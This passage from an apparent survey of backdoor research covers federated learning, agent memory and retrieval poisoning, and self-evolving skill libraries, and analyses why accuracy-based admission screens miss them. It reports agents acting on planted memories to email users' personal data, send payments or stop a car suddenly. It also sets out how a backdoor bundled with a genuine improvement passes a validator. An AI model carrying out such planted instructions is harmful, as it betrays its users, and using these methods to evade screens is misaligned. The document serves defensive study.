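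| Server's rule | Planes: clean accuracy | Planes: attack success | Sevens: clean accuracy | Sevens: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.3% | 71.4% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Krum | 81.7% | 12.8% | 95.5% | 98.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 67.4% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| RFA | 83.0% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| FedGrad | 84.6% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 8.0% |

Comparing the first and last rows approximates an accuracy screen, which compares a system with and without the bad contributions. Attack success differs by 66 percentage points on the planes and 87 on the sevens, but clean accuracy differs by only 0.3 points on both. An operator who tolerates a one-point difference in accuracy would accept the backdoored models. On the sevens, the attack succeeded slightly more often with Krum and RFA than with no defence, and these defences lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

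Some edge-case attacks lower accuracy so much that any accuracy test would catch them. When Nguyen and colleagues combined their edge-case attack with model replacement and left the server undefended, clean accuracy fell to 10% on both tasks, no better than guessing.

### Honest participants with the same rare images

The result most useful to a defender comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the rare inputs. The attacker held all, half or a tenth of them, and a few randomly chosen honest participants held the rest, correctly labelled.

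| Attacker's share of the rare examples | Honest participants holding the rest | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | Strongest |
| 50% | About 2% | Weaker, but still relatively strong |
| 10% | About 5% | Weakest |

The order was the same in all five tasks. The researchers believe that honest participants who train on correctly labelled examples erase the backdoor's effect.

The backdoor probably stayed strong when correct labels were as common as false ones largely because the attacker participated more often than each honest participant. In the CIFAR-10 system, the attacker took part every tenth round, while the server picked any given honest participant about once in 20 rounds. Each mislabelled plane therefore entered training twice as often as each correctly labelled one. With an even split of the images, false labels outnumbered correct ones by two to one during training. Correct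 labels outnumbered false ones by 4.5 to one when the attacker held a tenth of the images.

An attacker with a tenth of the images had fewer to train on, so some of the weakening at 10% may come from that rather than from correction by honest clients. The result still supports the earlier explanation of the dispute between the 2018 and 2019 papers.

Participants with unusual data can therefore help protect the model, even if they make up only a few per cent of the total. The operator doesn't need to suspect an attack or guess its target. But these participants must hold the kind of rare input that the attack targets, and the server must accept their updates.

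### The participant with 588 WOW planes

Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest images among the attacker and ten honest participants out of 200, then counted how often Krum picked each participant's update. Krum never picked an update from the attacker or from the ten honest participants, though the ten would have supplied about one in 20 of the adopted updates if Krum had chosen at random. Multi-Krum accepted some of the ten's updates, but only when several of the ten took part in the same round, because it rejects only a few updates at a time. It still used their updates much less often than those of other participants.

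A second experiment measured what this does to the model. Ninety-one honest participants trained on random portions of CIFAR-10. One of them, Client 0, also had 588 images of planes from WOW, an Icelandic airline, correctly labelled "airplane". An attacker spent 50 rounds trying to make the model call Southwest planes trucks. To measure fairness, Wang and colleagues divided the model's accuracy on the worst-served participant's data by its accuracy on the best-served participant's:

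$$\text{accuracy parity ratio} = \frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the accuracy on participant $i$'s data. A model that is right 90% of the time for one person and 45% for another has a ratio of at most 0.5.

Krum rejected the updates from both the attacker and Client 0 because they were too different from the rest. The backdoor failed, but the model couldn't recognise WOW planes, so the ratio was low. With no defence, Client 0's images improved the model and the ratio rose, but the backdoor also succeeded.

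Client 0 is an extreme case. If the researchers divided the 50,000 training images evenly, each participant had about 550, so more than half of Client 0's images showed planes from a single airline. Krum accepts only one update per round, so it nearly always rejected the other honest participants too. They lost little because their images were random samples from the same collection and other participants' updates could replace theirs, but no one else could supply the information in Client 0's airline images.

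The noise defence was also unfair, though less obviously. As Wang and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary planes or the whole test set. Average test accuracy would hide most of this extra loss, just as it hides the backdoor.

The same conflict appears in systems that learn to spot attacks on computer networks, where missing a rare case is itself a security failure. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that detection of rare attack types collapsed as the share of adversarial participants rose from 20% to 40%. The proposed explanation is that privacy noise scatters the honest updates about rare attacks, and robust aggregation then suppresses them because they look atypical. The paper presents this finding as specific to one configuration.

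*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists harms beyond reduced model quality to a participant whom a server wrongly flags, including damage to reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments. It recommends that developers weigh these harms against the risk of missing an attacker. Krum's designers did not face this choice because their rule assumes that honest participants have similar data and so does not allow for honest outliers.

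### Can a screen tell rare from malicious?

Client 0 trained the model to classify planes in an unfamiliar livery as planes, while the attacker trained it to classify planes in another unfamiliar livery as trucks. Client 0's labels are correct and the attacker's are wrong, but the server can't check this because it sees neither the images nor the labels. It also can't tell whether the labels are correct from the size of an update or its distance from other updates.

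Loss has the same weakness. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *FedPCA* that the model had a high loss both on participants with rare data and on participants with wrong labels. Methods that favour high-loss participants to improve fairness therefore amplify the wrong labels, while methods that suppress them to improve robustness also suppress the rare data. In principle, the two groups' losses can overlap completely.

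Their answer is a second measurement that ignores labels. It records how clearly the model's internal features separate a participant's data into groups, which indicates how well the model can handle those data. If the features separate poorly and the loss is high, the data are probably rare. If they separate well and the loss is still high, the model can handle the data but its predictions don't match the labels, so the labels are probably wrong. This works best when the mislabelled data are otherwise ordinary. An edge-case attacker's data are both rare and mislabelled. Because the method treats a high loss as normal for data the model handles poorly, it might well classify such an attacker as an honest participant with rare data. Participants also compute both measurements themselves, which is reasonable for finding honest labelling mistakes but a weak way to catch someone who lies.

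Other researchers looked for signs that distinguish an attack from rare data. FedGrad examines the last layer of each model, where attackers who pursue the same goal leave similar patterns. In a 100-round test on the plane task, it flagged every malicious participant but also 30% of the honest ones, down from 43% before Nguyen and colleagues added a step that considers each participant's history. Clean accuracy barely fell, presumably because the remaining honest participants covered the ordinary data, but clean accuracy can't show whether the excluded 30% were the ones with unusual photographs. FedGrad also benefits from having several attackers to compare, so its success when 25% of participants were malicious is weaker evidence that it would catch a lone attacker.

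In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) start from the idea that a backdoor has to work reliably through many rounds of training. They found that malicious participants' models vary unusually little in how they represent inputs, and they look for this uniformity using 64 images held by the server, so an honest participant is not suspect merely for being different. They report an average attack success rate of about 1.7% when participants' data differ, with clean accuracy within 1.5% of an unattacked system's. Researchers' results for their own defences need some caution, however. When Dao and colleagues ran a common set of tests on popular attacks and defences, both did less well than earlier papers had claimed, and several defences badly reduced accuracy.

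*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent response to the fairness problem, concerns systems that deliberately give more influence to participants whom the model serves badly. In these systems, each participant multiplies its update by a power of its loss, so a large update may come from a badly served participant rather than an attacker. FUSE gives the server 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. The server uses them to work out what an update about each class should look like, then checks whether a participant's update could be a plausibly sized mixture of such updates.

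An older screen that judges updates by size rejected 22% to 36% of submissions from the worst-served fifth of honest participants, averaged over seven attacks on each of four data sets. FUSE rejected 0% to 9.7% of that group's submissions and removed more of the malicious updates (86% to 99.8%, compared with 61% to 69%). In a test on handwritten digits, screening continued to assume four malicious submissions a round after the actual number had fallen to zero, so the server rejected honest submissions instead.

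Those seven attacks all aimed to damage the model generally, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. The theory behind FUSE also assumes that participants differ only in how much of each class they hold, and that one participant's planes look like another's. Client 0 breaks that assumption. Twenty trusted photographs of planes would probably include none from WOW, so an honest update about WOW planes might fit the expected mixture badly. Conversely, the paper states that neither check can identify a malicious update that fits the mixture and has a plausible size.

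## Trigger-keyed entries in agent memory and retrieval stores

In federated learning, an attacker has to fit a backdoor into weights that also process ordinary inputs. An attacker can more easily keep a backdoor separate from ordinary tasks in an agent's memory, because many agents read only a few of their stored entries for each task.

### From a query to an action

Take an agent that drives a car and keeps a store of past situations, each with the action that suited it. When a new situation arises, the agent compares the embedding $E(q)$ of its description, the query $q$, with the embedding $E(k)$ of every past situation $k$, usually by cosine similarity:

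$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(k)\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The agent fetches the $K$ entries with the highest similarity and gives them to its language model as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate. If the examples show a car slowing for a pedestrian, the agent will probably slow down too.

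Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a clock face can represent the embedding space, although real embeddings have far more than two dimensions. Each text is a hand on the clock. Ordinary cases point to the right, with a pedestrian at one o'clock, a traffic light at two and a merging lorry at three. An attacker has added two entries at nine o'clock that recommend a sudden stop. The agent fetches two entries for each query.

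An ordinary query points midway between one and two o'clock. It is 15 degrees from both the pedestrian case and the traffic light case, which gives a similarity of 0.97 with each. The planted entries are 135 degrees away, with a similarity of −0.71, so the agent doesn't fetch them. Adding the trigger to the same query moves it to midway between eight and nine, 15 degrees from the planted entries and at least 135 degrees from every ordinary case. The agent then fetches both planted entries, each of which contains a sudden stop, and probably stops.

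If the agent fetches the same entries as before, its language model receives exactly the same input, and its answer can change only through random variation. This puts a limit on what a held-out test can show. Let $r$ be the share of held-out tasks on which the agent fetches at least one planted entry. Random variation aside,

$$A(S,D)-A(S+c,D)\leq r$$

where $S$ is the agent with its existing store, $c$ the planted entries and $D$ the held-out set. If the agent fetches a planted entry on five tasks in 1,000, its accuracy can fall by at most half a percentage point. If it fetches none, the score stays the same.

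Backdoors in weights are seldom guaranteed to leave ordinary inputs unaffected. The racing-stripe weight in the toy classifier was an exception because it played no part in classifying ordinary photographs. With a retrieval store, an attacker can keep triggered and ordinary inputs separate in the same way without any training.

### AgentPoison

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) exploited this separation in AgentPoison, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on agents that retrieve from a memory or knowledge base. They tested it on three agents, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 as the main language models. Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are historical, but agents still use the retrieval mechanism.

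| Agent | What the store holds | Entries | Planted entries | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Past driving experiences | About 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | Wikipedia passages | About 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Health records | Past tasks the agent solved | About 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

The paper's headline poisoning rate is below 0.1%, but two entries in 700 is nearly three times that. The health-record agent originally had only four stored experiences. Almost every attack the researchers tried succeeded against a store that small, so they enlarged it to make the test harder.

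The attack relies on a trigger that moves any query containing it to a part of the embedding space away from ordinary queries. Triggered queries land close together there, regardless of their other content. The planted entries also contain the trigger, so they sit in the same place. Their distance from ordinary queries protects clean accuracy, and a handful of them can match all the triggered queries because those queries are so close together. Even a single planted entry gave an average retrieval success rate of 62%, so limiting how many entries each participant may add would be weak protection.

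Chen and colleagues report four measures, and each counts something different:

| Measure | What it counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success | Triggered inputs on which every case the agent fetches is a planted one | 81.2% |
| Action success | Of the inputs with successful retrieval, those on which the agent produces the attacker's chosen action, such as a sudden stop | 59.4% |
| End-to-end success | Triggered inputs that lead to the final harmful effect, such as a collision | 62.6% |
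| Clean accuracy | Inputs without the trigger on which the agent acts correctly | 0.74 points lower than without the attack |

The "average attack success rate" of over 80% in the abstract measures retrieval. About 63% of triggered inputs ended in harm.

The 63% end-to-end rate may overstate the attack's effect. If every harmful effect required both successful retrieval and the chosen action, the first two measures would imply a rate of about 49%, so some of the harm must have come about in another way. In the most extreme case, a health-record agent running on Llama 3 produced the chosen action in only 7.7% of the cases with successful retrieval, yet its end-to-end rate was 68.9%. The same agent got 67% of ordinary tasks wrong with no attack, so some of the "harmful effects" may be ordinary failures.

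The average accuracy loss of 0.74 points covers twelve combinations of agent, language model and retriever. It matches the published results only if combinations in which accuracy rose count as zero. If the gains offset the losses, the average loss is 0.03 points. The largest loss was 4.0 points, for a question-answering agent on Llama 3, and the largest gain was 3.3 points, for a health-record agent on the same model. That gain is probably noise, because the agent's accuracies are consistent with a test of 61 tasks, where 3.3 points would be a difference of two correct answers.

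### Applying a two-point tolerance

An accuracy screen that rejects additions to a store if they lower clean accuracy by more than two percentage points would have admitted most of these planted entries. Chen and colleagues also ran an older method, corpus poisoning, on the same agents. The table applies this screen to their results for GPT-3.5 with a contrastive retriever, which is trained to move the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

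| Agent | Clean accuracy, no attack | With AgentPoison | Decision | With corpus poisoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 91.6% | 91.1% | Admit | 86.8% | Reject |
| Question answering | 66.7% | 65.7% | Admit | 55.6% | Reject |
| Health records | 73.0% | 72.9% | Admit | 67.9% | Reject |

Accuracy tests catch corpus poisoning because, according to Chen and colleagues, it disrupts retrieval in general and so lowers accuracy on ordinary queries too. The tests miss selective poisoning such as AgentPoison, whose entries ordinary queries seldom retrieve.

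The screen also stops the less harmful attack, corpus poisoning, which had an end-to-end success rate of 49% to 51% with these settings, compared with 57% to 59% for AgentPoison. Because the screen responds to side effects on ordinary tasks, an attacker who reduces them can do more damage and still pass.

The pattern holds for the other models and retrievers. Across all twelve combinations, the two-point rule admits AgentPoison eleven times and rejects corpus poisoning every time. A five-point tolerance would have admitted corpus poisoning on the driving agent, where the drop was 4.8 points. These comparisons add all the planted entries at once, and an operator who tested the driving agent's 20 entries one at a time would probably have seen even smaller changes.

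### What the attacker needs

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic when an outside company hosts the store or when the store draws on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. When several agents share a memory, participants can write to it by design. AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker can inspect the embedding model, but triggers made for one embedding model often worked with others, including an OpenAI model available only as an online service.

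The trigger must also appear in the query, which can be the harder condition to meet. A planted entry keyed to a secret phrase has no effect until somebody supplies the phrase. An attacker who uses the agent can type it in, which might be enough to make a hospital's agent delete records. To harm another user, the attacker needs a way to put the phrase into that user's request.

Benchmarks from 2026 relax both assumptions. In several of them, the attacker has no direct access to the store and controls only something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The trigger can be an ordinary topic, which the victim mentions without knowing it is a trigger.

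### Topics as triggers

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, as assistants that remember their users. A document the user shares leads the assistant to save a false memory, for instance that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The memory has an effect only when a later conversation brings up the subject.

The researchers compared later conversations on related and unrelated topics. The ranges below cover the six models:

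| Kind of false memory | Stage | Related topic | Unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| About preferences or beliefs | Assistant retrieves the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| | Memory affects behaviour, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| | Whole attack succeeds | 41–74% | 0–1% |
| About how to carry out tasks | Assistant retrieves the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| | Memory affects behaviour, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
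| | Whole attack succeeds | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The 3% at the bottom of the last row is probably the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saved false memories about tasks in fewer than 7% of attempts. The other models saved them far more often. In a small check on three companies' public chat services, the assistants saved the false memory in 22 to 24 of 25 cases, but the check used only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

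A held-out set of unrelated conversations would seldom expose such a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often the assistant did what the attacker wanted, rather than accuracy, and with preferences and beliefs this happened in at most 1% of unrelated conversations. However, a held-out set is more likely to contain a trigger topic by chance than a secret phrase. If it included questions about drinks, the assistant would retrieve the memory more than nine times in ten.

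Such entries can last a long time. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, had an email assistant read one malicious message and then complete 100 harmless sessions. After that, the user raised a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The attack counted as a success if the assistant emailed the user's personal details to the attacker, so these rates measure the final effect:

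| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts, shown to the model in every session | 85% | 15% |
| Extracted facts, searched by similarity | 80% | 85% |
| Past conversations, searched by similarity | 85% | 80% |
| Recent history, kept in full | 100% | 60% |

The first and last types don't search for relevant entries. The model sees the whole list every time, or as much history as fits, so a harmful entry stays dormant because of a condition in its text, not because of retrieval. The model acts on the entry only when that condition holds. The limit $r$ is close to 100% here, so it gives an operator no information, even though the entry can have no effect on ordinary sessions.

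If 100 ordinary sessions passed without an incident, the rule of three would put the incident rate below about 3%, but only for sessions of that kind. The exact rates in the table are uncertain. When Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions in 20 further trials, success rates for the last two types of memory had standard deviations of 43 and 33 percentage points.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared entries that take effect only in a particular later context with simpler kinds of poisoning, using 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5. Without defences, a single openly harmful record produced the attacker's answer 45% of the time, compared with 52% for harmful content split across several records and 77% for context-dependent records. Screening entries one at a time can miss the split records, because each looks harmless until the agent fetches them together.

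*MemPoison* also reports an average clean accuracy of 94%, but this comes from runs with no harmful record in memory, so it is only a baseline, like the "clean" score in *BackdoorAgent*.

### True records, wrong lesson

An entry can mislead an agent without being false. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn general rules from genuine experiences that support those rules only in some situations. In a hypothetical example, a refund agent's records all concern small purchases, where skipping the receipt check did no harm. The agent stores the rule "skip the receipt check" and later applies it to a large purchase.

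With memories of this kind, DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved correctly on 99.4% of queries from the situations the experiences covered, but on only 26.7% of queries from outside them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52.0%. If an operator draws the held-out set from the same situations as the records, as is natural, the agent looks almost perfect. A situation outside the original range has the same effect as a trigger phrase, so no one has to supply one.

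The benchmark covers four other ways to interfere with how a memory forms, including one that changes only the order in which the agent processes the same genuine experiences. Across the six models, the average rate of adopting the attacker's preferred behaviour over all five methods ranged from 35% to 84% in multiple-choice cases and from 49% to 87% in free-text ones. Pan and colleagues count only the queries that a model answered correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. Each model therefore has its own set of queries, so the rates can't be used to rank the models by safety.

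### Harm on tasks that the agent completes

A planted entry often changes the agent's behaviour without making it fail the task, but the limit $r$ assumes that any such change causes failure. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested standing instructions without any trigger, such as one to send a certain person a small payment. The instruction appeared once, in something the agent read, and the agent then carried on with its ordinary work. The benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks, and the researchers ran them on five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6 Luna.

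Most of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, but they differed in how often they fetched it. A-MEM fetched it on 90% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 21% of them. Graphiti stored it just as reliably but fetched it on only 33% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 8% of them. Graphiti returns facts it has extracted from its records, and the instruction was often not among them. Across all five systems, the agent acted on a plain instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and in 9% to 46% after the researchers had refined the wording automatically.

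A fuller memory weakened the attack. In sequences that mixed several kinds of work, the agent carried out the instruction on 3% to 14% of later tasks. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, this fell to 0% to 5%, because the instruction had to compete with many more entries for retrieval. AgentPoison's entries avoid most of this competition because they occupy a nearly empty part of the embedding space, so 23,000 ordinary driving cases did little to reduce their retrieval.

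In the runs with a full memory, the agents completed almost as many of their assigned tasks with the harmful instruction as without it, probably because the test checks only whether the agent did what the user asked. An agent that updates the user's address and also sends a stranger ten dollars passes. For an operator who relies on accuracy, this is worse than a rare trigger, because adding more triggered cases to the held-out set helps only if the agent gets them wrong. Here the agent completes the user's task correctly and also follows the harmful instruction.

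Ordinary performance sometimes fell. In shorter runs with Letta, agents completed 69% of tasks with the plain instruction in memory and 54% with the refined one, a drop that most screening tests would catch. In three of the five systems, agents also became worse at answering questions about old conversations, so an operator who tested recall as well as task completion would have had a better chance of noticing a problem.

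### Deleting the entry

A harmful entry in a store should be easier to remove than a backdoor in weights, since an operator can delete one record and leave the rest alone. Gao and colleagues found that this works if the operator knows which record to delete. When they withheld the harmful record from agents that had given the attacker's answer in a triggered case, 92% of those answers became correct.

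Agents are much less reliable when they have to retrieve the record themselves. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 attacks through 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, including GPT-5.5. On average, the harmful content entered memory and stayed there in 84% of cases. The agent later recalled it in 76%, let it influence a decision in 54% and caused the intended harm in 50%. The largest drop came between recalling the content and letting it influence a decision, so the language model's judgement stopped more of these attacks than storage or retrieval did.

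The researchers then asked each poisoned agent to repair its memory without telling it which entry was harmful. The agents removed the harmful content in 86% of cases, but they did so without damaging legitimate memories in only 56% of cases.

No memory system in *MemSecBench* was the safest in every test. In one agent program, OpenClaw, replacing the built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the attack's success rate for all three language models. In another, Hermes, the same change raised the rate from 35% to 49% for one of those models. An operator can't assume that a memory system that resisted the attack better in one agent will do so in another.

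Deleting an entry also leaves behind any copies the agent has already made. An agent that follows a harmful instruction may include the instruction when it records what it did. Yang and colleagues found this in all five memory systems. With plain instructions, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved harmful content got at least some of it from a later entry. The problem spreads further if an agent turns its records into skills that other agents load.

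## Shared skills that pass their admission tests

Deleting a harmful record doesn't remove a skill that an agent has already written from it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillJack* with SkillX, which turns records of past runs into skills. On ten of 25 tasks, the agent chose a skill that automated detectors judged harmful. After the researchers deleted the poisoned records, it still did so on eight. If many agents share one library, such a skill also reaches people whose agents never saw the record, so it matters how the library decides which skills to admit.

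### SkillClaw's nightly comparison

*SkillClaw*, from a group at Alibaba, runs on a daily cycle. During the day, each user's agent loads skills from a common library, and the system records every session: the request, the tool calls, the errors and other feedback, and the final answer. It keeps the intermediate steps because most skill failures are procedural. A missing check or a wrongly formatted argument can ruin a task without showing up in the final answer.

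At night, a language model called the evolver reads the sessions, grouped by the skill they used. It compares successes and failures across users, then revises the skill, writes a new one or changes nothing. It also looks for procedures worth saving in the sessions that used no skill.

A validator tests each candidate skill before release. It picks relevant tasks from that day's sessions and runs them with both the current skill and the candidate, using the same environment and tools. A language model then compares the outcomes for task success and stable execution. If the candidate does better, every user gets it the next day. Otherwise the system keeps it on file without releasing it.

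This is stricter than the accuracy screen defined earlier, because a candidate has to improve the result. But the validation tasks come from the same day's use that prompted the proposal, and the published description includes no step for excluding sessions the evolver has already read. The validator may therefore test a candidate on the same problems the candidate was meant to fix.

In a simulated six-day deployment with eight users, the designers tracked four kinds of task, and the validator made 24 decisions. The evolver produced something new for 19 of them, and the validator accepted it in six. Scores rose for all four kinds of task, for example from 22.7% to 34.6% on search tasks.

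Some of this rise can't have come from better skills. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% after a night with no new search skill, and the whole gain on safety tasks, from 24% to 32%, also followed a night without changes. Both times, the validator reran the existing library, got a higher score and recorded it as the new best. The same skills can apparently score eight points apart on different nights. With swings this large, a skill that changes nothing could look like an improvement, although the designers expect that the library won't get worse because the validator admits only improvements.

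### How a useful skill can carry a backdoor

Suppose a shared library has a skill for processing expense claims. A candidate version adds a currency check, but it also approves claims without a receipt if they mention a certain conference. The validator tests both versions on 20 expense tasks from that day, none of which mentions the conference. The current version completes 12 and the candidate completes 17, so the candidate goes out to everyone.

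Without the currency check, the candidate would have tied at 12 and the validator would have rejected it. A rule requiring improvement stops a backdoor submitted on its own but admits one bundled with a real improvement.

A real improvement can even outweigh failures that the test does include. Let $a$ be the current skill's accuracy, $g$ the candidate's gain on ordinary tasks and $p$ the share of validation tasks that contain the trigger. If the candidate fails every triggered task, its accuracy differs from the current skill's by

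$$(1-p)\,g - p\,a$$

which is positive as long as

$$p < \frac{g}{g+a}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.25, so the candidate scores higher on average if fewer than 29% of the tasks contain the trigger. If five of the 20 tasks mention the conference and the candidate fails all five, it still scores 12.75 on average, against 12 for the current skill. The earlier limit on how far a backdoor can lower a score assumed no effect on ordinary inputs, but here a gain on those inputs cancels the loss.

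SkillClaw has some protection against this, because a model that compares outcomes might notice five unjustified approvals where a simple count wouldn't.

### SkillsVote's evidence requirements

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the control earlier, to the evidence that may change a skill. It splits each finished run into subtasks, each with a single goal and one main sign of success, and records whether that sign is objective feedback, a person's judgement or missing. It then works out whether the result came from an existing skill or from the agent's own exploration.

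Only a subtask that succeeded and produced a reusable discovery can change the library. Failed and uncertain subtasks are useful only for diagnosis. The system merges discoveries that support the same change, then makes the smallest justified edit to an existing skill, writes a new skill, or does nothing if the evidence is weak. Unlike SkillClaw, it doesn't rerun tasks with and without the change in any of these steps.

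Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three GPT models. With a skill library that grew during the test, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points. A simpler method, which turned finished runs into skills without working out what had caused the success, did equally well with GPT-5.2 but lowered accuracy with the other two models. SkillsVote raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from 51.1% to 53.7% but lowered its accuracy on the 30 hardest tasks from 40.7% to 34.0%.

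These tests included no attacker. The requirements seem better suited to preventing accidents than attacks, because they exclude lessons from failed runs. A malicious contribution can still complete its task and contain a real discovery. Merging also counts repeated observations as stronger support, although several may come from one person.

### Backdoors in skills that agents write

In 2026 several groups showed that an attacker who can't edit a skill library may still get a backdoor into it by influencing the experience that agents turn into skills. Most of these experiments had no accuracy screen, so high success rates alone don't show that the backdoors would have passed one.

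The best evidence on screening comes from Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*. They attacked four skill-writing systems, with Kimi-K2.5 as the language model, on spreadsheet tasks, questions about tables and questions about documents. One of the systems, SkillOpt, accepts a change only if the score on a held-out set, which had 40 tasks in these experiments, doesn't fall. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out an extra action chosen by the attacker on a triggered task, so the rates below measure the action stage, averaged over the three kinds of task.

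| System | Accuracy screen | Change in clean accuracy, compared with skills from clean experience | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | Yes | −1.1 points | 84.0% |
| SkillGrad | No, it accepts every change | −2.9 points | 83.2% |
| Trace2Skill | None described | −0.6 points | 76.8% |
| A-Evolve | None described | +0.1 points | 74.6% |

The screen gave no visible protection. In SkillOpt, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered spreadsheet tasks, 66.7% of table questions and 85.3% of document questions. The systems differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't show that a screen makes attacks more successful. The attacker could also rehearse the attack on a copy of the system, using the same 40 tasks as the screen. A secret held-out set would be a fairer test, but it would probably change little because the backdoor barely affected ordinary tasks.

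The screen did sometimes catch the harmful rule, rejecting it in one of five runs during one round of rehearsals on table questions. In a later round, the rule did worse because the evolver had bundled it with other edits that lowered clean accuracy. Such side effects also expose corpus poisoning in retrieval stores.

The agent usually completed the user's task too, as it did with the standing instructions planted in agent memory. Accuracy was at most 3.3 points lower on triggered tasks than on clean ones, so adding triggered tasks to the held-out set would hardly have helped.

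Lin and colleagues also tried to make agents give wrong answers, mainly with A-Evolve. Poisoning left clean accuracy on table questions at 86.2%, compared with 86.0% without it, but reduced accuracy on triggered questions to 19.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Kimi-K2.5, clean accuracy stayed at 86.8% and triggered accuracy fell only to 41.6%. A held-out set with enough triggered questions would reveal this kind of backdoor. The researchers didn't report a wrong-answer attack on SkillOpt, the one system with a screen.

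Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, attacked Trace2Skill and a system called SkillOpt, though they cite a different paper for SkillOpt than Lin and colleagues do. With their default Qwen model, the attack succeeded on 51.1% of triggered tasks in Trace2Skill and 45.6% in SkillOpt. With GPT-5.5, both rates were about 70%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed the task correctly, so the agent's ordinary mistakes lowered these rates. In SkillOpt, the Qwen agent completed only half of the triggered tasks, but it took the attacker's action in about 91% of the ones it completed.

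Clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower in SkillOpt and 5.0 points lower in Trace2Skill than after training on clean experience. These are differences of six and nine correct answers out of 180, which could easily be chance. This version of SkillOpt also chooses revisions by their held-out score, and the researchers mostly kept its default settings. They don't report which revisions it rejected, so the results suggest that backdoors got past the screen but don't show how often it stopped them.

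The backdoors in SkillOpt also survived later clean updates, with attack success still between 42% and 47% after up to five rounds. Unlike a backdoor in a federated model, which tends to fade, a written rule can stay in a skill until an update happens to edit it.

### SkillClaw without its validator

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested SkillClaw itself in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, with attackers supplying a tenth of the sessions. The evolver wrote the harmful behaviour into a skill in 546 of 600 trials. The rate ranged from 70 of 100 trials when GPT-5.4 acted as evolver to all 100 with two other language models.

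In these trials, the researchers switched off two optional checks, one on the quality of sessions and one that verifies a skill before publication, which is the step that matters most here. The trials therefore measured how readily the evolver proposes a poisoned skill, but not how often a validator would release one. The researchers also examined only the text of the skills and never ran the harmful behaviour, which didn't have to depend on a trigger.

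In a small test of usefulness, an agent with one poisoned skill fully solved 20 of 100 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 when it had no skill. This gives only a hint of how the skill would have done in SkillClaw's validation, which would have compared it with the current skill rather than with no skill. The 100 tasks also weren't a held-out set, because they had supplied the original experience.

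Ying and colleagues provide even less evidence about accuracy screens, since they don't describe one and didn't measure how well agents performed ordinary tasks. Agents chose a harmful skill on 56.2% of the targeted tasks in SkillX and 89.2% in a second system, Anything2Skill, but these rates don't measure how often the agents went on to cause harm. In SkillX, agents also chose harmful skills on three of 15 unrelated tasks, so the behaviour wasn't confined to a trigger.

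### Attempts that failed

Other researchers had much less success with some of these methods. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried the attacks from Ying's and Chen's groups on two systems, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, with nine attempts for each pairing of attack and system. The systems rejected 24 of the 36 attempts. Nine others left only part of the intended behaviour in a skill, and three left all of it.

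The rejections happened while the systems were analysing the recorded experience, before there was a finished skill to test, so they aren't evidence in favour of accuracy screens. They suggest that a model reading the experience can recognise some openly harmful behaviour.

The method from Chen and colleagues failed to produce the complete behaviour in any of its 18 attempts, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine of the attempts made on it. Yet Chen's group had reported success in 369 of 600 trials on Trace2Skill. The groups defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues required the complete behaviour, while Chen's group looked for new text that matched a predefined rule. In their own main comparison, Zhang and colleagues also report a 93.6% success rate for the same method on one benchmark in Trace2Skill, judged by the agent's final answers. Because the results vary so much, three successes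 in 36 can't be treated as a general rate.

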